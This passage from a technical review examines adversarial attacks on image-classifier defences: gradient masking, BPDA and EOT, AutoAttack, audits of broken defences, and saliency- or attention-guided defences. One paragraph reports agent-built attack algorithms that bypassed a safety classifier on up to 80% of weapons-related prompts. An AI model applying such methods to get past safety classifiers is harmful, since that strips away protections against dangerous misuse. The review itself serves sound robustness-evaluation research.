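Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to attack thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value with a row of yes-or-no answers to whether the value exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Its developers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, at a budget of about 8/255. The attack replaced each threshold with a ramp when calculating gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%.

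Random defences need a different technique. If a defence crops or scrambles each image at random, the gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over *n* draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the defence's randomness:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_k}(x), y)$$

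Stochastic activation pruning switches off a classifier's internal units at random. An attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with perturbations of about 8/255. The defence's original evaluation used only a single gradient step.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet photograph. Its developers had called an attack over many random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

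Some defences instead process an image over many rounds, feeding each result into the next, which can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large. Classifiers that view an image through a series of windows could have this problem too, and they often choose each window in a discrete step. An attacker can combine BPDA and EOT in such cases, as Athalye and colleagues did against a defence that dropped random pixels and then reconstructed them.

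### Choosing what to maximise

The ordinary choice is the classification loss of the whole defended system. An attacker can also target the mask directly. If *O* is the set of object pixels, one possible objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(z(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i\in O} m_i(x+\delta)$$

The second part rewards the attacker for pushing the object out of the mask, and λ sets the weight of this part. For a defence that trains the attention map to stay on the object, the same sum can be taken over the map's values. The distract loss of Chen, He and colleagues is similar.

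Adding terms to an attack's loss function can weaken the attack. Tramèr and colleagues advise leaving them out unless they are necessary, and say that a loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. A loss that measures only how far the mask moves is not consistent, because a perturbation can shift the mask a long way without changing the label.

A tester can guard against a bad choice of λ by trying several values, including zero, and counting an image as robust only if the classifier withstands every attempt. Athalye and colleagues recommend the same rule for any group of attacks. If two attacks each fool a classifier on 40% of images, their combined success could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how much the two sets of images overlap.

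Another objective avoids the mask and the label altogether. The attacker picks a natural image *x\** from another class and looks for a perturbation that makes the two images match at some internal layer *h*, by minimising

$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x^*)\|_2^2$$

If the match is close and *h* comes after the mask, the rest of the network processes the attacked image as it would *x\**. Tramèr and colleagues found this approach effective against many defences designed to detect adversarial examples.

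They also found that complex defences often depend on only one or two parts, and that attacking just those parts can work better than attacking the whole defence. For example, the feature-focusing defence FGAA was much less accurate under an attack on its first added module than under PGD.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

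- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not always succeed.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

If an attack is working properly, it should succeed at least as often when the attacker has more steps, access to the model's weights or a larger budget. The attacker could always stop after one step, ignore the weights or use only part of the budget.

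The simplest check is to run the attack for more steps. The classifier's accuracy should level off, and should hardly change when the attack restarts from new random points. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the reported figure is too high.

A tester should also raise the budget until the defence fails completely. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. A ten-class classifier tested on equal numbers of each class then cannot score above 10%, so a higher score means that the attack is failing.

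Two more checks do not use the defended model's gradients. A transfer attack uses perturbations made on another network, as in the test of JARN. In a gradient-free attack, the tester sends the defended classifier many altered images and keeps the changes that lower its confidence. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training failed a transfer test before anyone had built an attack specifically for it. Its developers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but perturbations made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%.

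The undefended network also provides a check on the attack. If the attack cannot bring an ordinary network's accuracy close to 0% at 8/255, the attack is probably faulty. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The likely reason is that the defence weakens the attack used in training, so the network never learns from strong adversarial examples.

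A defence can show none of the five signs and still mask its gradients, because the list does not cover every form of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues cautioned from the start that it might not. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient proof that gradients were not masked, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

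### AutoAttack

PGD has settings, such as the step size, that testers can easily get wrong. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers don't have to choose most of these settings. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them.

The first attack is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and, when progress stalls, returns to the best point found so far and continues with smaller steps.

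The second is Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. If $S_{(1)} \ge S_{(2)} \ge S_{(3)}$ are the three highest class scores, its basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{S_y - \max_{i\neq y} S_i}{S_{(1)} - S_{(3)}}$$

Cross-entropy can fail when a network's scores are very large. Suppose the scores are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for two others. The correct class has a probability of about 0.87, and the loss has a clear gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the predicted labels unchanged, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient vanishes. The DLR loss is −0.5 in both cases. AutoAttack's standard version uses a targeted form of this loss, which aims at the most likely wrong classes in turn.

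The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and then checks whether it is within the allowed size. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square blocks of the image and keeps any change that brings the classifier closer to an error.

Any attacker can run AutoAttack, so a defence that fails it is not robust. Passing it is weaker evidence, because three of its four attacks follow the classifier's gradient. A thresholded mask or a random crop can make that gradient unreliable and so weaken all three at once. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use the gradient, but it is usually weaker than a gradient-based attack that works. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 tested in *MeanSparse*, Square Attack left accuracy at 57.4%, and Auto-PGD with both losses reduced it to 49.1%. A defence that only disabled the gradient-based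 attacks on that network would have appeared to add about 8 percentage points of robustness.

RobustBench deals with this problem by restricting which models it accepts. A model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output each time it sees the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. Classifiers that use thresholded edge maps or random crops would usually break at least one of these rules. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

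### What re-tests of many defences found

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The table compares some of the original results with the re-tests. The perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 was about 8/255.

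| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy reported by its developers | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Random pixel removal, patch replacement and similar changes | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
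| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

PixelDefend uses an image generator to move each picture towards a more probable one before classification. Adding it to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust, and adding thermometer encoding to such a network made it considerably less robust. The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their results held up.

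By 2020, evaluations of nearly all new defences included some form of adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still bypassed all thirteen defences they studied, most of which added no robustness. Many of the earlier evaluations had reused an attack designed for another defence. All thirteen defences had passed peer review at leading conferences, and Tramèr and colleagues chose them before testing and reported every result, so they did not get this outcome by picking easy targets.

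One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, works much like a mask inside the network. In each layer it keeps the *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is little use for predicting the scores at nearby points. The developers intended this to stop gradient-based attacks. A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists a version with 79.28% accuracy on clean images and 18.50% under AutoAttack, at a budget of about 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under the same attack.

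That network, from 2018, ranked 29th out of 45 defences on the leaderboard, ahead of several published in 2019 and 2020. Four defences scored below 2%, although each had clean accuracy of about 89% or more. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models and found that robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, often by more than 10 points.

Some later defences adapt to each image at test time by adjusting the image or the network before giving an answer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine of them in 2022 and found that none was much better than a fixed network, and that some made the underlying network less robust.

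In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Such failures have continued despite guidance on how to avoid them. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that progress has been slow even against small perturbations, often because evaluations were not rigorous. They expect language models to be even harder to evaluate, because what counts as a successful attack on them is less clear.

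Feature-focus defences use many of the same components as the defences audited, including crops, thresholds, pixel removal and random choices, so they need the same tests. However, these audits were not surveys of feature-focus defences, and they do not show that every such defence must fail.

### The current leaders

According to Bunzel, *MeanSparse* models rank first on RobustBench for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as of July 2026. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

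| | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-94-16 | Swin-L |
| Clean accuracy | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Same network before *MeanSparse* | 73.71% | 59.56% |

Both networks are large and owe most of their robustness to adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network has 94 layers, each 16 times the standard width, and its developers trained it on both real and synthetic images. The ImageNet network is a transformer. Only one of the 30 models on the ImageNet leaderboard uses extra data.

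*MeanSparse* then adds a step to the finished network that replaces any value close to its internal channel's average over the training images with that average. This step suppresses features, so it fits the broad definition of a feature-focus defence, but it accounts for only 1.57 of the 75.28 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.56 of the 62.12 on ImageNet. Neither leader crops the image, uses a saliency map or favours the object over the background.

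Even these small gains may be overstated, because the step masks gradients. A small change to a value inside the blocked range doesn't affect the output, so the gradient there is zero. *MeanSparse* checked for this problem on the smaller ResNet-18. Under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, adding the step raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.3%, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

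They also designed an adaptive attack. It subtracts a penalty from the usual loss whenever a perturbation changes features that the new step would block, which steers the attack towards features that get through:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \big\| b_i \odot (a_i(x) - a_i(x+\delta)) \big\|_p^q$$

Here $a_i(x)$ holds the features entering the *i*-th added step, and $b_i$ is 1 for the features that step blocks on the clean image and 0 for the rest. *p* and *q* were either both 1 or both 2. Under ordinary PGD with 50 steps, the addition had raised accuracy from 51.56% to 53.89%. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy slightly, to 53.56%.

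But the adaptive attack was weaker than the standard one. Auto-PGD, which was not adapted to the addition, reduced the same network's accuracy to 50.37%, compared with 49.12% before the addition. The adaptive attack was based on ordinary PGD, so its result mostly reflects the weaker optimiser. The attack's penalty may also be a poor choice, since it discourages the attacker from pushing a feature just outside the blocked range, where the output suddenly jumps. A more convincing test would start from Auto-PGD and use BPDA to supply a gradient in the blocked range.

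The figures from before the addition are therefore the safer benchmarks for other defences. On CIFAR-10 the difference hardly matters, because few feature-focus defences come close to either figure.

### Evaluations run by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Proper testing is therefore slow, and most defences never undergo it. AI agents that read a defence's code and write attacks against it might change this.

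Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well language models can attack defences. They began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed these down to 211 that described clearly different defences and had public code. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of work, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness.

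For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed versions of the images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its clean value. The agent works in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in the first version of the study, got 31 of the 51 defences running as a single function and made 22 of those differentiable. Its one-step gradient attack worked on 13, and full PGD broke 11.

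An agent would use BPDA in the second stage, but it often could not find a good substitute for the non-differentiable step. In one case, a model replaced such a step with an invented gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. This gradient was not zero, but it was useless for finding adversarial examples. The agents never worked out how to fix gradients masked in this way. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library.

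The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher success rates for attacks. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, although the two were almost equal on the simplified ones, at 79% and 75%. An agent's failure to break a defence is no evidence that the defence is robust, since the agent may never have got the code to run. These results are for 2025 models and are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

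Other tools automate the checks without trying to invent an attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens a model for gradient masking before testing it, partly by measuring the gap between white-box and black-box results. Its evaluation used ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. RobustBench's rules exclude most defences with unusable gradients, so these models are a limited test of whether the screening would catch a defence built on hard masks or random crops.

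The clearest sign of progress comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini*, agents such as Claude Code and Codex developed new attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones. Against a model built to screen out unsafe requests, the best new algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. These agents started with more than 30 known attacks and a working script for scoring new ones, whereas the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had to get each defence running themselves. The best single model failed to do this for 20 of the 51 real defences.

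## Experiments that alter salient and background regions before classification

Defences that change the image before classification use a saliency or attention map to set how strongly they alter each region. Many protect the object and disrupt the background, because the background usually matters less to the label. Others disrupt the regions with the most attention, because a perturbation probably does most of its damage there.

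### How Pixel Deflection works

Prakash and colleagues designed Pixel Deflection to disturb the background but keep most of it, because classifiers rely on context. For example, most classifiers are less confident that a picture shows an aeroplane if the sky is missing.

The defence first locates the object with its weighted average of the class activation maps for the five highest-scoring classes, $c_1$ to $c_5$, so that a change in the top class does less to mislead it:

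$$\widehat M(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{M_{c_k}(i,j)}{2^k}$$

It then divides the result by its largest value, so that the map peaks at 1.

Next, the defence picks a pixel at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. It replaces the pixel only if the map's value at that position is lower than the number, so a pixel with a value of 0.2 is replaced 80% of the times it is picked, and a pixel at the map's peak is never replaced. The replacement is a copy of another pixel, chosen at random from a small window around the first. The defence repeats this process 100 times, which changes at most about 0.1% of the image.

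The last step removes noise, including the noise that the replacements have just added. The defence separates brightness from colour, rewrites the image as a combination of wavelets, and moves every wavelet coefficient *c* towards zero:

$$c' = \mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(|c| - T,\, 0), \qquad T \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_x}$$

Here σ sets the assumed noise level and $\sigma_x$ measures how widely the image's own coefficients vary at that scale and orientation. Where the image has strong detail, the threshold *T* is low, so little of the detail is lost. When Prakash and colleagues set small coefficients to zero and left the others unchanged, instead of shrinking them gently, accuracy on clean images was 39.5% rather than 98.9%.

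### Results against an oblivious attacker

Prakash and colleagues tested the defence only against oblivious attacks, using ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. They excluded images that the network had misclassified before the attack, which left about 76% of the sample.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) reduced accuracy to 4.8%. Pixel Deflection raised it to 92.7% in a single run, and to 98.0% when the defence processed each image ten times and took the most common answer. Under FGSM, Pixel Deflection raised accuracy from 20.0% to 81.5%. These figures exclude images that the network misclassified before any attack. Including them would lower every figure, and the 98.0% would become about 74%.

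It may seem surprising that such a small change to the image can undo an attack, since about 99.9% of the pixels keep their perturbation until the denoising step. The likely reason is that C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2 + c\,\max\Big(S_y - \max_{j\neq y} S_j,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where *c* balances the two terms. Once a wrong class leads the correct one by κ, the second term stops falling, and the attack can improve only by making the perturbation smaller. If κ is near zero, the finished image lies almost on the boundary between two classes, and nearly any disturbance can push it back.

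Other results fit this explanation. Wavelet denoising alone, without the map or pixel replacement, gave 95.4% accuracy under C&W, and ordinary JPEG compression gave 85.5%. The full defence was less effective against FGSM, which doesn't stop near the decision boundary, and its accuracy fell to 70.4% under larger FGSM perturbations.

### What the map added

Prakash and colleagues also ran Pixel Deflection without the map, so every pixel in the image was equally likely to be replaced. The table gives the recovery rate, the share of misclassified images that the network classified correctly after the defence. The DeepFool attack repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary, which it estimates using a linear approximation of the network.

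| Version of the defence | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, no map | 0.735 | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| Replacement guided by the map | 0.746 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.952 |
| Map and wavelet denoising | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.981 |

The map, which was meant to focus the defence on the object, raised the recovery rate by about 1.5 percentage points on average and slightly lowered it under DeepFool. Random replacement therefore accounts for nearly all of the recovery, even when it falls on the object only in proportion to the object's size.

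### Attacking the complete defence

Prakash and colleagues made the replacement step non-differentiable because attackers can easily compute gradients through a smooth filter. They did not test PGD, which they thought scaled poorly to large images.

Athalye and Carlini then attacked the defence on ImageNet using PGD, with BPDA (which substitutes a usable gradient for a step that has none) to get past the replacement step. They reduced accuracy to 0% with a perturbation limit of 4/255, which was stricter than the limit in the original tests. They also tried to make the defended network output a randomly chosen target class, and 97% of these attacks succeeded. They counted an attack as successful only if the network output the target at least nine times out of ten.

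The simplest form of BPDA was enough, without a separate term to change the map, because the defence replaces so few pixels that it hardly changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this form of BPDA also works against blurring and JPEG compression, because they too hardly change the image.

Neither paper tested an adversarially trained network for comparison. The best ImageNet networks on RobustBench keep about 62% accuracy under AutoAttack at the perturbation size where Pixel Deflection's accuracy fell to zero.

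### Compressing the background more heavily

JPEG compression is a less random way to disrupt the background. It divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Coarse rounding removes faint, fine patterns, which can include much of a perturbation, but it also removes detail the classifier needs.

In *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) presented a companion defence that compressed blocks outside the salient regions more heavily. They found that attacks disturbed the saliency map even though they did not target it. The map reflected the wrong class as well as the right one, so the defence preserved some regions that supported the error. To make the map more stable, they added small random changes to the image and to the map network's internal values,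 then averaged the resulting maps.

They tested this on 300 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. Under oblivious attacks, accuracy was 52% with plain JPEG compression, 65% with the original map and 82% with the averaged map.

The map appears to help much more here than in Pixel Deflection. The first gain is easier to interpret because images compressed with the original map were about as close to the original images as those compressed with plain JPEG. Images compressed with the averaged map had about a third less error, so some of the second gain may come from damaging the image less overall. A control that varied the compression randomly between blocks would show whether it matters which blocks are compressed more, or only that the compression varies.

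These results provide little evidence about whether the defence resists an attacker who knows about it. Prakash and colleagues did not compute gradients through the compression or the map, and simple BPDA works well against JPEG.

Tran, Patrick and colleagues (2020), in *SAD*, proposed a similar defence that takes its map from PiCANet, a separate saliency model. It averages the predicted saliency in each 8-by-8 window, on a scale from 0 to 255, and uses the average to choose from a list of JPEG quality levels:

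$$C(W_{ij}) = Q\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\mathrm{Sal}_{ij}\,|Q|}{255} \right\rfloor\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Sal}_{ij}$ is the average saliency of window $W_{ij}$, and |*Q*| is the number of quality levels in *Q*. If *Q* is the list 50, 70, 90, indexed from zero, a window with an average saliency of 40 gets quality 50 and one with an average of 200 gets quality 90.

Tran and colleagues tested SAD against FGSM and DeepFool attacks computed on a VGG16 classifier without accounting for the compression or the saliency map. They passed the cleaned images to three saliency models and compared the predicted maps with maps marked by people. They left tests of classification accuracy to future work, so the experiment does not show whether SAD makes a classifier robust.

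Even by this measure, the benefit was small. On 1,000 photographs of complex scenes, maps from the saliency model BASNet had a correlation of 0.912 with the human maps before the FGSM attack and 0.843 after it. SAD raised the correlation to 0.851 or 0.862, depending on the quality list. Plain JPEG gave 0.840, and SHIELD, which chooses the quality of each block at random, gave 0.830.

SHIELD is the closest method to SAD without the saliency map, though its quality levels may differ. Comparing the two suggests that the map helped somewhat against FGSM. DeepFool hardly affected the saliency models, and under that attack the saliency maps were slightly worse with SAD than with no cleaning.

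### Masking regions with low activation

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, used attention maps to alter the training images as well. They computed Grad-CAM maps with a ResNet-50, masked the regions where activation was low, and retrained a small convolutional network on the masked images. One version set those regions to zero, and another blurred them. A third compared the two networks' maps and masked regions that only the small network had used.

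They attacked the retrained networks with FGSM and PGD at budgets from 0.01 to 0.10, for pixel values from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.03 is about 8/255. Their attack equations use only the classifier's gradient, with none through Grad-CAM, so the tests did not attack the mask. The study includes no adversarially trained network.

Wang and colleagues reported the largest gains under PGD for blurring. On CIFAR-10, the original network's accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 0.02, while the network trained on blurred images scored 10.17%, about what guessing would give with ten classes. On CIFAR-100, the network trained on blurred images scored between 0.74% and 1.20%, and guessing among 100 classes would give 1%.

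The network's accuracy also barely changed as the attack became stronger. On CIFAR-10, it was 10.06% at a budget of 0.01 and 9.89% at a budget of 0.1. A working attack should push accuracy below the 10% expected by chance, as it did for the original network, because it alters each image separately to cause a wrong answer. A constant 10% suggests that the attack was failing or that the network was giving nearly every attacked image the same label, and neither would make the network useful under attack.

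The other masks did not produce this pattern, but they did not resist the attacks either. Masking only the regions unique to the small network raised accuracy under FGSM from 7.34% to 8.51% at a budget of 0.03, but accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%. Setting regions to zero helped against PGD only at the smallest budgets.

The network trained on unmasked images is the ablation without the map. Comparison with it shows that masking had some effect on FGSM, but there was no control with random masks of the same size. The retrained networks also had 100 more passes over training images, which could explain some of the small differences.

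### More noise where attention is highest

Diffusion purification starts from the idea that strong random noise can drown out a perturbation. It adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it:

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\bar\alpha(t)}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon$$

Here *x′* is the attacked image and, in this formula only, ϵ is random noise. As *t* rises, $\bar\alpha(t)$ falls, so the result contains less of the image and more noise. There must be enough noise to remove the perturbation, but not so much that it destroys the object.

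*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using more noise where the classifier's attention is high and less elsewhere. Pixel Deflection does the reverse, altering regions with high attention less than the rest of the image. Experiments by Luo and colleagues give some support to *Divide and Conquer*, since most of a perturbation's effect on the classifier came from the part on the object.

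The attention map comes from the classifier's internal activations. For each block of layers, the defence combines the sizes of the activations at each position, enlarges the result to the size of the image and applies a threshold. The final mask *M* includes every position that passes the threshold in at least one block. The defence then mixes two noisy copies of the image, one with a high noise level $t_l$ and one with a low level $t_s$:

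$$x(t_l, t_s) = M \odot x(t_l) + (1-M)\odot x(t_s)$$

The diffusion model first reconstructs the heavily noised regions, using the rest of the picture as context, and then removes the remaining noise from the whole image.

Pei and colleagues tested the method with several adaptive attacks. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and all use the same classifier architecture. The PGD attack used EOT, which averages gradients over the defence's random draws.

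| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network in the comparison | 88.54% | 65.93% | 63.38% |
| Purification with uniform noise | 90.07% | 56.84% | 63.6% |
| Purification with more noise where attention is high | 93.16% | 59.38% | 80.45% |

The fairest comparison uses each defence's lowest score, and by that measure adversarial training beats the attention-guided method by 63.38% to 59.38%. With a larger classifier the gap is wider, 66.56% to 59.79%. The attention-guided method had the best clean accuracy and appeared far ahead under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack left its accuracy 21 points higher than PGD did, so AutoAttack cannot have been working well against this defence.

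On ImageNet, the attention-guided method scored 60.06% and the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison scored 39.11%. But the attack on ImageNet used only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10.

Pei and colleagues also reported 86.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT. This is weak evidence of robustness. A diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably, so treating it as if it returned its input gives a poor gradient, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains.

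### Whether the gradients were good enough

For their main attacks, Pei and colleagues used a surrogate process, a substitute for the denoising process that makes its gradient easier to compute. *ADBM* (2024) points out that this does not compute the full gradient of diffusion purification. Pei and colleagues had cut the memory needed for one CIFAR-10 image from 27.4 to 3.4 gigabytes, partly to make full gradients practical, so an attack that used them should have been feasible.

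The mask's threshold gives no usable gradient, and the description of the attacks includes no smooth substitute for it, so the attacks probably treated the mask as fixed. An attacker could instead try to change the mask to move the heavy noise away from the pixels that matter most to the attack.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) showed how much exact gradients can matter. Its attack saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step. To compute the gradient, it works backwards and reruns one step at a time, so it never has to keep the whole calculation in memory.

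This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 42.75% against purification with uniform noise, at a budget of 8/255. An earlier attack left it at 61.57% under the same checking procedure, and the defence's developers had reported 70.64%. Accuracy with a second kind of diffusion purifier fell from 67.65% to 35.29%.

Du and colleagues did not test the attention-guided version. Pei and colleagues had measured 56.84% accuracy for uniform purification, about 14 points above the result with exact gradients. If the attention-guided version lost as much, its accuracy would be about 45%, similar to that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2017. This estimate is rough because the two evaluations used different images and attack settings.

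Purification may also work for a reason its designers did not intend. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that much of its robustness comes from randomness, which makes it hard for an attacker to find an effective direction. Under attacks that took away this benefit, the purifiers were poor at removing perturbations. Extra noise in high-attention regions might therefore help by making gradients less predictable there, even if it removes little of the perturbation.

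Standard purifiers can fail completely against attacks outside the usual per-pixel budget. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two of them under DiffBreak, an attack that uses broad, smooth changes instead of fine noise. Such changes are hard for diffusion models to remove because they resemble the content of natural images. These results are not directly comparable with those at 8/255, because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes.

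Pei and colleagues' ablations don't isolate the effect of the mask. Leaving any one block out of the attention map lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points, similar to the variation between repeated runs (standard deviation 1.25 points). They also varied the threshold and the two noise levels. Comparing their method with one that uses uniform noise doesn't isolate the mask's effect either, because the two methods also denoise images differently.

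The most useful control would reverse the mask to put the heavy noise on the background, with everything else kept the same. That would directly compare the idea that a defence should disrupt the salient region with the idea that it should disrupt the background.

### Removing influential pixels and restoring them

In *Invariance-powered Trustworthy Defense via Remove Then Restore*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deleted the pixels that most influenced the prediction. They first split each perturbation in two according to the gradient of the prediction probability at each pixel. The part at high-gradient pixels did nearly as much damage as the whole perturbation, while the rest did little.

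Fu and colleagues' defence sets a pixel to zero if its gradient is at least 1.5 times the average. This also removes useful evidence, since the same pixels help to identify the object. A generative network therefore fills in the missing content from the remaining pixels. They trained this network on images attacked with FGSM and PGD, but kept the classifier fixed.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the defended network's accuracy was 81.56% on clean images, 86.03% under PGD and 82.48% under AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Fu and colleagues called these attacks white-box, but the attacks evidently did not exploit the weaknesses of the complete defence.

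The higher scores plausibly arise because the perturbations reveal the correct label. FGSM and PGD use that label to compute a perturbation, so a restoring network trained on attacked images could learn to infer the label from the perturbation. It would then do better on attacked images than on clean ones.

Fu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 52.98%, about 33 points lower than under PGD. They did not explain which parts of the defence BPDA approximated or whether the attack was designed to change the mask. Designing it to do so properly would be difficult because the mask already depends on a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives or a smooth substitute to work out how the mask responds to changes in the image.

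In the same study, an adversarially trained network scored 54.88% under AutoAttack, slightly above the defence's result under BPDA. But Fu and colleagues copied the results for other defences from earlier papers, and some of those results also show higher accuracy under attack than on clean images, so the comparison is unreliable and could err in either direction.

The ablation is more informative about what the removal step contributes:

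| Version, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.89% | 1.37% | 0.00% |
| Removing pixels only | 88.89% | 26.41% | 21.12% |
| Restoring only | 77.32% | 77.10% | 73.05% |
| Removing and restoring | 78.94% | 85.62% | 71.11% |

The restoring network achieved most of the gain without pixel removal. Adding removal raised accuracy by 8.5 points under PGD but lowered it by 1.9 points under AutoAttack. The complete defence also includes a training penalty, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 82.48%. Fu and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with BPDA, so it measures each part only against attacks that did not account for the whole defence.

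### Protecting the saliency model itself

Every defence that uses a saliency model depends on that model working under attack. One response is to apply diffusion purification to salient object detection, the task of outlining the main object in a picture. The purifier cleans the image, the detector outlines the object, and another network refines the outline.

Purification slightly harms clean images, so a system of this kind tries to detect whether an image has been attacked. It uses a classifier trained to recognise attacked images, and also compares the outlines from before and after purification. If both checks suggest the image is clean, the system keeps the original outline.

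Tests of one such system included an adaptive attack with BPDA and EOT, at a budget of 10/255. The detector's F-measure, which combines how much of the object it finds with how much of its outline is correct, fell by at most 14%. The oblivious PGD tests allowed twice the budget, so the two sets of results are not comparable. The study did not test adversarial training, which the system's developers considered too resource-intensive for this task.

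The adaptive attacker knew about the detector and the purifier but did not target the checks that decide whether to use the purified result. If an attacker fooled both checks, the system would use the original, unpurified outline. An attacker could try to pass the comparison by searching for a perturbation that produces similar wrong outlines before and after purification.

The saliency map is this system's output, so an ablation cannot remove it. The tests also do not measure whether a more reliable map makes an image classifier more robust. Measuring that would require using the protected detector in a defence such as SAD and attacking the detector, the compression and the classifier together.

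## Experiments with networks that look at one region at a time

People see sharply only in a small area around the point they are looking at, less than 1% of the visual field, and take in a scene by moving their eyes from point to point. Several defences copy part of this process by cropping an image around a chosen point, blurring everything far from that point, or letting a network pick a series of regions to examine. These techniques are called foveation, after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision.

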